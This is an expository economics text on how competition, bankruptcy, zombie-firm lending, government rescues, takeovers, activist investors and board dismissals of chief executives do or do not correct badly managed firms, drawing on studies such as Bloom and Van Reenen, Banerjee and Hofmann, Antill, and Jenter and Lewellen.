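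These effects are large and support the view that outside pressure improves companies. But the estimate for mergers counts only the benefits of better management. In the model, a firm gains no extra power to raise prices when it buys a competitor's plant, although the risk that it will is the usual reason for restricting mergers. The simulation also compares economies that have settled into a long-run pattern, so it doesn't show how quickly a particular plant gets a better owner.

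### Closing bad firms or frightening them

Firms are usually more productive and better managed where competition is stronger. Competition may raise the average by driving the worst firms out of business, or it may frighten managers into improving. Closure usually takes years of losses, but a frightened manager who knows what to change can act within months.

Ready-mix concrete is delivered wet and can't travel far, so each area is nearly a separate market, and some areas have many more plants than others. Syverson found that plants in more competitive areas were more productive on average and differed less in productivity, which is what one would expect if competition had closed the least productive ones.

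Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, tested that explanation in the same industry in three ways. He examined whether customers shifted more towards productive plants in competitive areas, and he corrected the productivity figures for plant closures. He also checked whether competition mainly raised productivity at the bottom of the range, as it should if it works by removing the worst plants. None of the tests showed stronger selection in competitive areas. Instead, plants seemed to become more productive when they faced more competition.

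Fear may not fully explain this. Backus suggested that managers may pay more attention under competition, but also that plants with many neighbours may specialise in certain jobs. A specialised plant could be more productive without correcting any mistake. Bloom and Van Reenen found that managers in more competitive industries did not work longer hours, though hours are a poor measure of how hard or how well people work.

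British hospitals provide further evidence that competition can improve organisations without closing them. Politicians decide which public hospitals close and tend to spare those in areas where elections are closely contested, so some areas have more hospitals for reasons that have little to do with management. Bloom and colleagues reported in 2012 that hospitals in those areas were better managed and their patients more likely to survive. Since politicians controlled the closures, competition probably improved the hospitals themselves rather than removing the worst ones.

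But pressure improves a firm only if the people in charge recognise the problem. An experiment in India showed that they can fail badly at this.

### The Indian textile experiment

Bloom and colleagues summarise an experiment on 28 textile plants in India. A team from Stanford University and the World Bank offered free management consulting to a randomly chosen group of the plants and used the rest as a comparison. The consultants helped the chosen plants adopt basic practices, such as recording defects in the cloth, tracking yarn stocks and maintaining the machines on a schedule. Because the plants that got help were chosen at random, the experiment could show that better management caused better results, whereas the surveys could show only that the two went together.

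Productivity rose by 18 percent on average, though the gain took several months to appear as the plants gradually adopted the new practices. The experiment involved few plants in a single industry, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere, but the gain is strong evidence that these owners had not been running their plants as well as they could.

In *Does Management Matter?*, which reported the full results in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors concluded that the firms had not made the changes themselves mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had not heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would pay. Competition had not driven out the badly run firms, because the better ones could not easily expand. Their growth seemed to be limited by how much time their owners had to manage more plants.

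Bloom and colleagues report that plants were more likely to adopt the practices when production was going badly, and that owners were reluctant when it was going well. This supports the idea that pressure leads firms to improve. But the owners had been under pressure before the consultants arrived and still had not known what to do.

The researchers returned to the firms eight or nine years after the experiment and published their findings in 2020. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still well ahead of the plants that had not received the full help. The practices had spread to other plants that the same firms owned, but very few had spread to other firms, so the imitation that Alchian expected had hardly begun.

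The practices that disappeared had often depended on one person. According to Bloom and colleagues in the 2025 paper, the most common reason management got worse was that the plant manager had left. A correction can therefore be lost without anyone deciding to reverse it. A study that stopped after the first year would have missed this.

### What protects a badly managed firm

Weak competition, the difficulty Winter raised, is the most obvious reason badly managed firms last. In Bloom and Van Reenen's survey, firms that reported many competitors scored about 0.16 points higher on management than those that reported only a few. Firms also scored higher in industries with more imports and those where profits had been low.

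This may understate the effect of competition, because a well-managed firm can drive its rivals out of business and then report that it has few of them. But taken at face value, the effect is modest. The gap between firms at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 1.06 points, almost seven times as large.

Inherited control also protects badly managed firms. In the survey, family ownership did no harm by itself, and family firms that hired a professional chief executive were run as well as others. The badly managed family firms were mainly those that passed the top job to the eldest son. Such firms made up about 15 percent of the British and French samples but only about 3 percent of the German and American ones. An heir who has known since childhood that he will run the company faces no competition for the job and may have less reason to prepare for it.

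Families can keep such a firm alive because they do not need to earn a normal return on their money. Suppose a family owns a factory worth $10 million, has no debt, and makes $200,000 a year from it. A competitor with the same factory and the same managers that had borrowed the $10 million at 8 percent would owe $800,000 a year in interest and would soon be in trouble. The family firm takes in more cash than it spends, so it can carry on for decades if the family accepts a lower return than it could get by selling the factory and investing the money. It differs from a zombie firm, which cannot cover its interest payments and needs patient lenders to survive.

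Tax policy can help families keep control of their firms. At the time of the survey, Britain fully exempted a typical inherited business of this size from estate tax, while the United States gave no substantial exemption. But in the larger 2012 data set, private firms still run by their founders were the worst managed on average, so inheritance is not the only problem. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the creativity and appetite for risk that help someone start a company may not be what it needs once it has over a hundred employees.

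Owners may also not know how their firm compares with others, as happened at the Indian textile firms and Jensen's tire manufacturers. Local competitors can help even if they take no customers, because owners and regulators can compare the firm with them. If a company is alone in its area, they can compare it only with its own past.

Finally, changing how people work is expensive, even for a firm that knows it should. The 2025 model implies that changing management practices quickly costs more than changing the amount of equipment. Its estimates also imply that practices decay by about 6 percent a year if nobody maintains them, so a plant that stops investing in them would lose half of its management quality in about eleven years. A decline this slow is easy to miss from year to year.

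### Is the tail thinner where competition is strong?

Defenders of market discipline can reply that the worst firms survive mainly where competition is missing. Bloom and Van Reenen found that among firms that had few competitors or passed control to the eldest son, 8.9 percent (roughly 37 of 415) scored 2 or less on management. Among firms with many competitors and no such rule of succession, 2.7 percent (roughly 8 of 307) scored that low. More than half of these low scores seem to be associated with weak competition or inherited control.

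Other patterns support the same conclusion. The 2016 study by Bloom and colleagues found that older firms had higher management scores, with less variation among them, as one would expect if the worst firms close young. Brazil and India have many more very badly managed firms than the United States, where the best-managed firms also tend to be larger. In the 2025 paper, about a quarter of the average management gap between the United States and other countries arose because well-managed firms had a smaller share of employment elsewhere.

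The reply is probably right that competition makes very bad management less common, but the evidence does not show how much of the difference is due to competition. The two groups differed in family succession as well as in the number of rivals. Bloom and Van Reenen found no statistically reliable link between competition and the spread of management scores, though their sample may have been too small. The American results suggest that markets there reward good firms more, but Dosi and colleagues found selection to be about as weak in the United States as in Europe.

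Government bodies score worse on management than private firms on average. Bloom and colleagues compared organisations of similar size in the same country, including factories, shops, hospitals and schools, and found a gap of 0.14 points. Most of the gap came from weaker incentives, because public bodies more often promoted people for length of service and left poor performers in their jobs. But 0.14 points is about a fifth of the standard deviation among manufacturers. If both groups vary as much as manufacturers do and their scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen public organisation would be better managed than a randomly chosen private one about 44 percent of the time.

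## Bankruptcy

A firm that has borrowed must pay its lenders on fixed dates, unlike a family firm with no debt. If the borrower can't pay, the lenders can force changes that its customers and shareholders failed to bring about. In bankruptcy, a court oversees those changes. The firm may come out with new owners and smaller debts, or it may close.

### From the first loss to the court

The path to bankruptcy usually begins with losses, which a firm covers by spending its savings, selling assets or borrowing more. As cash runs short, it may break a condition of a loan before it misses any payment. For example, a bank may require that a company's debts stay below four times its annual earnings, and check this every quarter. If the company breaks this condition, the bank can demand early repayment, though banks often settle for a higher interest rate or tighter limits on spending. Bonds tend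 to have fewer conditions. A company that misses an interest payment on a bond typically has 30 days to pay before the bondholders can demand all their money.

The firm and its lenders then negotiate, often for several months. Lenders may agree to wait, accept less, or take shares in exchange for debt. Restructurings outside court reached record highs in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Mega Bankruptcies Surge in First Half of 2025*. If the talks fail, the firm can file for bankruptcy.

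American companies mostly use one of two chapters of the federal bankruptcy code. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells what the firm owns and shares out the proceeds. Under Chapter 11, the firm keeps operating, usually with its managers still in charge, while it works out a plan for its debts. Creditors must stop trying to collect as soon as it files. For the first 120 days only the firm may propose a plan, and the judge can extend this to 18 months. Creditors then vote in groups. A group accepts the plan if those in favour make up more than half of the voters and are owed at least two-thirds of the total debt owed to the voters.

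A firm that settles its plan with the main lenders before filing can leave court within a month or two, while a large disputed case can take well over a year. Waldock (2019), in *A Typology of U.S. Corporate Bankruptcy*, found that nearly 60 percent of large firms had negotiated with creditors and others before entering Chapter 11. About two-thirds aimed to reorganise and the rest to sell nearly everything they owned. Excluding cases with major lawsuits, only 5 percent aimed to reorganise but ended up in liquidation. For large firms, much of the decision therefore comes before the filing. Small firms have less control over the outcome. Morrison (2007), in *Bankruptcy Decision Making*, noted that many try to reorganise but most end in liquidation.

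Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, had struggled for years before it first filed for bankruptcy in November 2024. It left bankruptcy the following March and filed again in August 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the airline reached a deal with its bondholders in March 2026 and planned to leave bankruptcy by the summer. Then the conflict in the Middle East pushed up fuel prices, and the airline could not raise the hundreds of millions of dollars it needed. It stopped flying on May 2, 2026, about eighteen months after its first filing.

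The last step is for somebody else to use the failed firm's assets. OPB's *Spirit Airlines has stopped flying. Here's what happens next* (2026) reported that Spirit had leased 66 of its aircraft and owned 28 more that it would sell in the liquidation. Airliners have buyers all over the world, but a specialised factory in a small town may have none. *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy* (Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson, 2019) compared the assets of liquidated and reorganised firms, using the random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges are more likely than others to liquidate, so similar firms can have different outcomes by chance. In the long run, the assets of liquidated firms were used less than those of reorganised firms, mainly where there were few potential users or finance was hard to get.

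### What a shortage of cash reveals

Firms go bankrupt when they cannot pay their debts, whatever the cause. Suppose two retailers adopt the same bad pricing policy, each loses $10 million a year because of it, and neither can borrow. If one has $15 million in cash and the other has $150 million, the first runs out after a year and a half and the second after fifteen years. In general, a firm with reserves *C* that loses *ℓ* a year can last *C*/*ℓ* years, so the delay before bankruptcy depends as much on its past savings as on the size of its mistake.

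If the same policy cuts a third retailer's annual profit from $30 million to $20 million, the firm never runs out of cash, so bankruptcy never corrects the mistake.

A sound firm can also fail. Suppose a retailer earns $10 million a year and has $5 million in the bank, but a $60 million loan falls due during a banking crisis. It can't pay, even if the business would be worth $100 million to a buyer who could wait. Chapter 11 exists largely to give firms like this one time to replace the loan without closing their shops.

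Heavy borrowing, which Jensen favoured, shortens the delay before correction by keeping a firm's reserves small. But it also leaves a sound firm less able to survive a bad year, so correcting firms sooner this way means that more sound firms fail.

### Zombie firms

The best evidence on how often lenders keep failing firms out of bankruptcy comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. *Corporate zombies* (Banerjee and Hofmann, 2020) examined almost 32,000 listed companies in 14 rich countries. It counted a firm as a zombie if, for two years in a row, its earnings before interest and tax were smaller than its interest payments and its stock market valuation, relative to the cost of replacing its assets, was below the median for its industry. The valuation condition excludes young companies that lose money now but that investors expect to do well.

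The share of zombies rose from about 4 percent of listed firms in the late 1980s to 15 percent in 2017. It jumped in recessions and only partly fell back afterwards. The level depends on the definition. Banerjee and Hofmann's earlier study, *The rise of zombie firms* (2018), put the share at about 2 percent in the 1980s and 12 percent in 2016, as Central Banking's *Zombie firms drag down productivity in economy* reported. The latest BIS figure, from about 2021, is more than 17 percent, according to Economic Policy's *The Rise of Corporate Zombies*. Zombies are mostly small companies, and in 2017 they employed only 5 percent of the workers at listed firms. The BIS data leave out unlisted companies, where the share of zombies may well be higher.

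Half of the firms that became zombies were still zombies seven years later. Of the 12,727 cases since the mid-1980s, about a quarter ended with the firm leaving the market through failure, merger or takeover, and about 60 percent ended in recovery. But in 2017 a recovered zombie had a 17 percent chance of becoming one again within a year, compared with about 3 percent for a firm that had never been one.

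On average, the zombies that left the market were more productive and lost less money than those that stayed, but they had more debt, equal to 29 percent of their assets compared with 21 percent. Banerjee and Hofmann concluded that debt and interest costs matter more for exit than performance does. Takeovers could explain part of the pattern, since a buyer would presumably choose the better zombies. Performance also had some role in Banerjee and Hofmann's statistical model of exit, where more productive and more profitable firms were less likely to disappear, other things being equal. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the two retailers with different reserves were typical.

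### Why lenders wait

A bank may have good reasons not to close a firm that cannot pay. Suppose it has lent $50 million to a struggling manufacturer and would recover $20 million by shutting the firm down. The $30 million loss would immediately reduce the bank's capital, perhaps below what regulators require. If the bank instead lends the firm another $3 million to cover this year's interest, it can keep the loan on its books at full value. Banerjee and Hofmann cite research showing that weak Japanese banks lent this way in the 1990s. The share of zombie firms in Japan fell in the 2000s after its banks had dealt with their bad loans and rebuilt their capital.

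Low interest rates also help zombies survive, because they reduce the payments these firms have to make and the return a bank gives up by waiting. Investors help keep these firms alive too. For their size, zombies raised more money than other companies by issuing new shares.

This patience lets some firms recover, and a lender can't know in advance which ones will. But zombies keep workers and customers that better firms could use. Banerjee and Hofmann estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in the share of zombies lowers a country's productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points in the long run.

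### How many firms file

Bankruptcy filings by larger American firms have been unusually high. S&P Global (2025) counted 717 in the first eleven months of 2025, more than the 687 in all of 2024. Lazzaro and Khan (2026), in *US corporate bankruptcy filings accelerate further in December 2025*, reported another 72 in December and the highest annual total in 15 years. S&P counted 372 in the first half of 2026, the most in any first half since 2010, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *372 large US bankruptcies get unexpected credit market response*.

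S&P's list includes some publicly traded companies with as little as $2 million in assets or debts. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in Large Corporate Bankruptcy and Financial Distress* (2025), which covers only firms with more than $100 million in assets, counted 117 filings in the year to June 2025, compared with an average of 81 a year. Over the following year, large filings fell from their peak but were still 22 percent above the historical average, according to Law360's *Big Corporate Ch. 7s And 11s Up 22% In Turbulent Economy*.

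American businesses of all sizes filed for bankruptcy 25,467 times in the first nine months of 2026, 7 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Greek news site bankingnews.gr (2026). That is a rate of about 34,000 filings a year, equal to roughly half a percent of the country's more than six million employers. Most failing businesses never reach a bankruptcy court. Between 2002 and 2003, about 541,000 small American businesses shut down, but only about 35,000 businesses of any size filed for bankruptcy in 2003. A low filing rate therefore doesn't mean few firms fail, and a rising one may reflect higher interest rates or fuel prices rather than faster correction of mistakes.

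### Do the right firms survive?

If bankruptcy worked well as a test, courts would close the firms that are worth more in pieces and save the rest. *Do the right firms survive bankruptcy?* (Antill, 2022) examines whether this happens in large American cases. Because each firm is either closed or saved, nobody observes what its creditors would have recovered under the other outcome. Antill estimated those recoveries with a statistical model that relied partly on the random assignment of judges.

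Antill found that firms were often liquidated when reorganisation would have paid creditors more, which cost creditors billions of dollars a year. In an earlier summary of the work, he reported that very few firms had reorganised when liquidation would have been better.

The costly liquidations were concentrated in "363 sales", named after the section of the bankruptcy code that lets managers sell the firm's assets, or the whole firm, without a creditor vote. Antill suggested that some managers may sell to please senior lenders, who get paid first, or to get a job with the buyer. He also estimated that creditors would have recovered much more if courts had followed a statistical model using only information available at the start of the case.

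These are false corrections of the organisation, but not necessarily of its leaders, who may have deserved to lose their jobs. Antill's summary counts the sale of a whole working business as a liquidation, so in some of these cases the business carried on under a new owner and the creditors got too little for it.

By contrast, Michael Lemmon, Yung-Yu Ma and Elizabeth Tashjian found in 2009 that Chapter 11 effectively separated firms that should continue from those that should not, according to strategy+business' *The Effectiveness of Bankruptcy Proceedings*. *Bankruptcy as Filtering Failure*, which covers large public cases from 1981 to 2010, found that firms that came out of bankruptcy did not catch up with their industries and that judges seemed too ready to save some of them, which is the opposite of the problem Antill found.

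The studies disagree partly because they use different standards. A company can lag behind its industry for years and still be worth more to its creditors open than closed. Antill's question is closer to the one a bankruptcy judge has to answer, and random assignment gives his estimates a firmer basis than a comparison with industry averages. But his result depends on how well his model predicts what would have happened otherwise.

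### When the state pays

A firm can also avoid the test if the government rescues it. The economist János Kornai studied this in socialist Hungary, where state-owned firms that lost money almost never closed. He called it the soft budget constraint. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its spending from its own income or eventually shut down. The constraint is soft if the firm can rely on somebody else, usually the state, to cover the shortfall with subsidies, tax relief, cheap loans or favourable prices.

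Kornai thought the expectation of rescue did more damage than the money spent on it. A manager who expects a rescue has less reason to cut costs and more reason to spend time with ministers, even in years when the firm needs no help.

Governments find it hard to rule out rescues for much the same reason that banks keep lending to zombie firms. If closing a factory would cost the state $800 million in benefits and lost taxes, and rescuing it would cost $500 million, the rescue looks cheaper every time. Managers can foresee this, so they may not believe a minister who promises never to pay.

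The American government let Spirit Airlines close. Officials spent weeks discussing a $500 million package that would have given the state control of most of the airline's shares, according to Klein in *Inside Spirit Airlines’ failed ‘Hail Mary’ to the Trump administration*. After the talks failed, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said, "We oftentimes don't have half a billion dollars laying around."

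In 2009, the US government put about $50 billion into General Motors, but it also forced out the chief executive and took the company through bankruptcy in 40 days. The old shareholders lost their investment. A rescue can therefore include correction, though in this case politicians decided when it came and how far it went. When a firm is too large to be allowed to fail, how soon it is corrected depends partly on how quickly the government acts.

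### The threat of bankruptcy

Defenders of market discipline can reply that bankruptcy needn't happen often to be useful, because managers who fear it will correct their mistakes before their firms fail. Suppose a chief executive earns $2 million a year and would lose five years' pay if her firm failed. A risky plan that raises the yearly chance of failure from 1 percent to 3 percent costs her an expected $200,000 a year. That is enough to make her hesitate, but a large bonus for growth could easily outweigh it.

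Financial distress can damage managers' careers. In a 1989 study of distressed American firms, Stuart Gilson found that 52 percent changed a senior manager in any given year, and that none of the managers who left worked for another exchange-listed firm for at least three years.

Bankruptcy law also appears to affect firms that never file. Corbae and D'Erasmo estimated a model of American companies and used it to simulate a reform that would give bankrupt firms a fresh start. In the simulation, the reform changed how much firms borrowed and at what cost, and the economy used resources 2.6 percent more efficiently. Lin found in *Efficient Bankruptcy, Bargaining Power, and AI Innovation* that when bankruptcy courts gained capacity, creditors became more willing to accept out-of-court debt deals from moderately distressed firms, because the firms' threat to file was more credible.

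This evidence supports the reply only indirectly. Corbae and D'Erasmo's gains come from a simulation, and in Lin's study the threat of bankruptcy influenced creditors, not managers. Neither study shows a manager dropping a bad policy for fear of bankruptcy. Fear also works only if managers know what to change, and the Indian textile owners did not. The threat may also have weakened. Banerjee and Hofmann found that since the early 2000s zombie firms had been paying about the same interest as other firms and selling off assets no faster, even as they fell further behind in productivity.

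## Takeovers, activist investors and the dismissal of chief executives

Bankruptcy does not correct mistakes at a company that can still pay its debts, such as the retailer whose pricing policy cut its annual profit from $30 million to $20 million. But the policy costs the shareholders $10 million a year, and somebody who bought the company and dropped the policy could collect that money.

In 1965 the legal scholar Henry Manne proposed a theory of the market for corporate control, in which rival teams of managers compete to run companies. According to Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup*, poor management lowers the share price, which attracts people who think they could run the firm better. They offer shareholders more than the market price, buy enough shares to take control, and profit when the shares rise.

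Suppose investors value the retailer at ten times its annual profit and it has 20 million shares. The company is worth $200 million, or $10 a share, under its present managers, and would be worth $300 million, or $15 a share, under managers who dropped the policy. A bidder offers $13 a share, a premium of 30 percent, about typical for takeovers in the early 1980s. It pays $260 million for the shares and $10 million to bankers and lawyers. The old shareholders gain $60 million, the bidder gains $30 million, and the managers lose their jobs.

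The premium and the fees also mean that a bid is profitable only if the mistake is large enough. If the policy had cut profit only to $23 million, the company would be worth $230 million, and the bidder would have to spend $309 million to get a firm worth $300 million once the policy was reversed. A mistake that costs almost a quarter of a firm's profit can therefore be too small to attract a bid. The bidder must also work out whether the managers are to blame, since a recession lowers share prices too.

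### Why shareholders may refuse a good offer

Even a large mistake may not lead to a takeover. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed that a company with many small shareholders can be badly run and still be safe from bidders.

Suppose a shareholder with a hundred shares in the retailer expects the bid to succeed. She can sell for $13 a share, or keep her shares while the others sell, in which case each will be worth $15 because the company will be better run. Her hundred shares are too few to affect the outcome, so she keeps them. Every other small shareholder reasons the same way and the bid fails, although all of them would have been better off if it had succeeded. The bidder could offer the full $15, but it would then pay $300 million for a company worth $300 million and lose the $10 million in fees.

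A bidder can get round the problem by buying shares quietly before it makes an offer. Each share bought at $10 gains $5, so the retailer's bidder would need 2 million shares, a tenth of the company, to cover its fees. But American investors who want to influence a company must disclose their holding once it passes 5 percent, and the price tends to rise when they do. Grossman and Hart's solution was for companies to write rules that let a successful bidder treat the remaining shareholders worse. The small shareholder would take the $13 if holding out left her with shares worth only $12.50. The problem also shrinks when a few investors own large blocks, because each knows the bid may fail without him.

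### How managers defend themselves

Managers have long been able to make a takeover bid more expensive. In 1868 the railroad owner Cornelius Vanderbilt began secretly buying shares in the Erie Railroad. According to the story retold in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Davidoff Solomon, 2014), the people in control found out and printed new shares for as long as he kept buying. Vanderbilt lost over $1 million and never gained control of the company.

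The modern version is the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. Suppose the retailer's bidder has reached 20 percent, or 4 million shares, and each of the other 16 million shares carries the right to buy one more at half price. If the other shareholders all use that right, the company has 36 million shares and the bidder's stake falls to 11 percent. Bidders almost always avoid this by negotiating with the board, which can cancel the pill, or by trying to replace the board at the next annual meeting.

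A staggered board makes replacement slower because shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year, so a bidder has to win at two annual meetings to get a majority. The bidder must keep its money ready for more than a year while the company's value, and perhaps the cost of borrowing, changes.

A bidder may have no chance of taking over a company with dual-class shares. *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control* (Grossman and Hart, 1987) describes a company's securities as carrying a claim on its income and a right to vote. Dual-class companies separate the two. A founder who owns 10 percent of the shares, each with ten votes, has 53 percent of the votes if all other shares have one. She can reject every offer while other shareholders bear 90 percent of the losses from her mistakes.

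American states added their own takeover defences in the 1980s. Under the strictest, called business combination laws, a bidder that buys a large stake without the board's approval must wait three to five years before merging with the company. The delay mattered because many bidders planned to repay their loans by selling parts of the company. By 1990 these laws covered more than 95 percent of American companies, weighted by assets.

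### How rare hostile takeovers are

Cain and colleagues collected successful takeovers of American public companies from 1965 to 2013, leaving out banks, railroads, airlines and utilities. They called a deal hostile if the bidder was uninvited and the target resisted for a time. In 1967, just before a federal law regulated such bids, 40 percent of successful takeovers were hostile. That share has averaged below 5 percent since the late 1980s.

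A company's chance of being taken over by a hostile bidder was always small. It peaked at 0.52 percent a year in 1973, reached 0.23 percent in 1987, and stayed between almost zero and 0.10 percent from 1995 to 2013. At 0.10 percent a year, a company would have about a 2 percent chance of being taken over this way in twenty years.

Takeovers of all kinds were much more common, with 4,453 mergers in about 199,000 company-years of data, or 2.2 percent a year. Some managers probably agreed to friendly deals because they feared hostile ones, so the hostile count understates the pressure. But friendly bidders also buy well-run companies, often on terms that suit the departing managers.

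### What managers do when they feel safe

If fear of a takeover keeps managers alert, firms should get worse when a law removes that fear. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested this with the business combination laws. An American company follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, which is often not where it operates. Two factories in New York can therefore face the same local economy while their owners follow different corporate laws. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, an owner incorporated there gained protection, but one incorporated in California did not. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared changes at many such factories.

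In the companies protected from takeover, wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for white-collar staff. The companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, so their size hardly changed. Productivity fell, and return on capital fell by nearly 1 percent. The managers seemed to prefer a quiet life, in which they avoided the trouble of closing bad plants or starting good ones. Economists had often assumed that unsupervised managers would build empires instead.

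The losses may be limited to industries with little competition. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* found that after the laws passed, operating performance dropped significantly in those industries but not in competitive ones. Pressure from customers and rivals may therefore correct some of the same failings as the threat of takeover. If so, their combined effect is smaller than separate studies of each would suggest.

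Two lawyers, Catan and Kahan (2014), raise a serious objection to this whole line of research in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*. They argue that the laws gave most companies little extra protection, because those companies could already use a poison pill, which is a stronger defence. They also repeated several of the studies and found that the results did not survive closer checks. The published version of the hostile takeover study, Cain, McKeon and Davidoff Solomon (2017), strengthens their objection. It found that business combination laws had no discernible effect on hostile bids, which makes it hard to see why the laws would have led managers to relax.

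Bertrand and Mullainathan could answer that bidders thought the laws important enough to fight in court, and that managers may have felt safer whether or not they were. But the evidence that takeover threats improve management is weaker than it first appears. Cain and colleagues did find that companies with more overall legal protection against takeovers had lower market values, although they got higher premiums when a bid came. *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, a survey of the research by Karpoff and Wittry (2022), concludes that the costs and benefits of defences differ between firms and over a firm's life. A more pessimistic review, *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, finds no meaningful benefits from the market for corporate control. That seems too strong given the plants that improved after better-managed firms bought them, but most of those sales were probably friendly.

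### Changing a company without buying it

An activist investor buys a small stake in a company and tries to persuade or force the board to change course. In the United States, an activist whose stake passes 5 percent must file a public form, Schedule 13D, with the securities regulator. The activist usually demands something specific, such as a new strategy, the sale of a division or the whole company, or a new chief executive. If the board refuses, the activist can nominate its own candidates for director and ask the other shareholders to vote for them. Many boards settle before the vote by giving the activist a seat or two.

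An activist campaign is much cheaper than a takeover. Suppose an activist owns 6 percent of the retailer, worth $12 million, and spends $2 million on a campaign. If the board drops the pricing policy and the company's value rises from $200 million to $300 million, the stake gains $6 million. The campaign would break even if it raised the company's value by about $33 million, whereas the bidder needed a rise of at least $70 million, so activists can profit from correcting smaller mistakes than bidders can.

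But the other shareholders get $94 million of the gain without paying for any of the campaign. *Activism and Takeovers* points out that free-riding affects both methods. In a takeover, shareholders demand the value of the improvement before they sell, and in a campaign they wait for the activist to produce it. Some campaigns that would benefit shareholders as a whole will never start, because no single investor owns enough to make them worthwhile.

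Activist investors ran sharply fewer campaigns during the 2026 American proxy season, when most companies hold their annual meetings, according to Duman's *The 2026 Proxy Season Quietly Rewired How Shareholder Power Works* (2026). Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026) reports that the remaining activists concentrated more on mergers and sales of companies, and used AI to find targets. Britain accounted for 57 percent of European campaign activity in the first half of the year, according to Hunt's *London becomes activist capital of Europe as investors pressure firms over AI* (2026).

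When shareholders vote, boards usually win. Kingsdale Advisors (2026), a Toronto firm that helps companies fight contests with activists, reported that more contests reached a vote than in any of the previous four years, and that management won 76 percent of them. The figure leaves out disputes that were settled, where activists may have done better.

Some of these disputes now concern AI. Hunt reports that investors in London were pressing companies about their AI plans, and *Shareholder Activism in 2026* (Duman, 2026) lists demands for better oversight of AI among the season's main themes. But an activist still needs a sign that something has gone wrong before a campaign is worth its cost.

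### Chief executives who leave because of poor results

Most chief executives will never face a bidder or an activist. Dismissal by their own board is a more immediate risk, but such dismissals are hard to count. Companies don't have to say why a chief executive left, and both sides usually prefer to call the departure a retirement. Researchers have mostly relied on rules that sort departures into forced and voluntary. The most popular rule counts a departure as forced if the press reports it that way. Without such a report, it treats most unexplained departures before age 60 as forced and nearly all later ones as voluntary.

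Jenter and Lewellen (2020) avoided these labels in *Performance-induced CEO turnover* by asking how many departures would not have happened if the company had performed well, whoever made the decision. Their data cover 2,727 departures at 2,977 listed American companies between 1993 and 2011. They measured performance by share returns relative to the rest of the industry.

The first of their two methods assumes that when a chief executive in the best-performing tenth of companies leaves, performance has nothing to do with it. In that group, 7.7 percent left each year. In the worst-performing tenth, 18.7 percent left. Part of the second group would have gone anyway, because of age or illness for example. If *p* is the chance of leaving at a given level of performance and *q* is the chance of leaving for other reasons, the chance of a performance-induced departure is

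(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) = (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) ≈ 0.12.

The denominator allows for chief executives who had two reasons to leave in the same year, such as a 65-year-old with terrible results who was about to retire. Averaged over all companies, the rate of performance-induced departures was 4.4 percent a year. Since 11.7 percent of chief executives left each year for any reason, these made up about 38 percent of departures.

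This estimate is probably too low, because even a company in the top tenth may lose a chief executive who would have stayed if it had done better still. The second method therefore separately estimates departures that become rarer as performance improves and departures that don't depend on performance. It puts the performance-related departures at 6.4 percent a year, or 55 percent of all departures. The usual labels put forced departures at only 2.8 percent a year. They missed many cases, since departures labelled voluntary also became more common as performance got worse, rising from 6.8 percent a year among the best performers to 13.7 percent among the worst.

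The labels also gave a misleading picture of long-serving chief executives:

| Year in the job | Performance-induced departures (percent a year) | Departures labelled forced (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| 7 to 8 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| 17 or later | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Earlier researchers took the steep fall in the last column as evidence that chief executives gradually gain control of their boards. Jenter and Lewellen think much of the fall occurs because long-serving executives are older, so the usual rule labels their departures voluntary.

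Even bad performers can keep their jobs for years. At the 5th percentile of performance, the second method puts the rate of removal for poor results at 13.3 percent a year. A chief executive whose results stayed that poor would have about an even chance of keeping her job for five years if she didn't leave for any other reason. At the average rate of 6.4 percent, it would take more than ten years for half of a group of chief executives to lose their jobs over poor results.

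### How much boards remember

Economists usually model a board as learning about a fixed quality, the chief executive's ability, from noisy yearly results. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₜ be the results in the first *t* years, measured from what the board expected when it hired her. Let *r* be the precision of one year's results and *τ* the precision of the board's first opinion. The board's best estimate of her ability is then

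*r* (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₜ) / (*τ* + *rt*).

Every year counts equally, so each new result matters less as the record grows. If *r* and *τ* are equal, one year's result has a weight of one half after the first year and one tenth after the ninth. A board that has seen nine good years should therefore worry little about a bad tenth year.

Jenter and Lewellen found that chief executives' departures depended mainly on results from the most recent three to four years, and that older results had almost no effect. Within that period, performance three years before a departure counted about a third as much as performance one year before. Boards also reacted as strongly to new results in a chief executive's tenth year as near the start of her tenure, as if they had learned little about her in the meantime.

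Boards may have good reason to give recent results more weight, because the market or the company can change so that someone who was right for the job five years ago no longer is. In the model, if each year's changes double the board's uncertainty, the board should give last year's results half the weight of this year's. But this explanation fits the data only if a chief executive's ability or match with the company changes very quickly. Boards may also use the threat of dismissal to make chief executives work hard, in which case recent results matter most even if ability is constant.

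Boards that judge chief executives mainly on recent results are less likely to correct mistakes whose harm appears late. If a chief executive cuts research and raises profits for four years, the board may consider her a success, and the damage may appear under her successor. Share prices should reflect the damage earlier if investors foresee it, but investors often know less about the company than its managers do.

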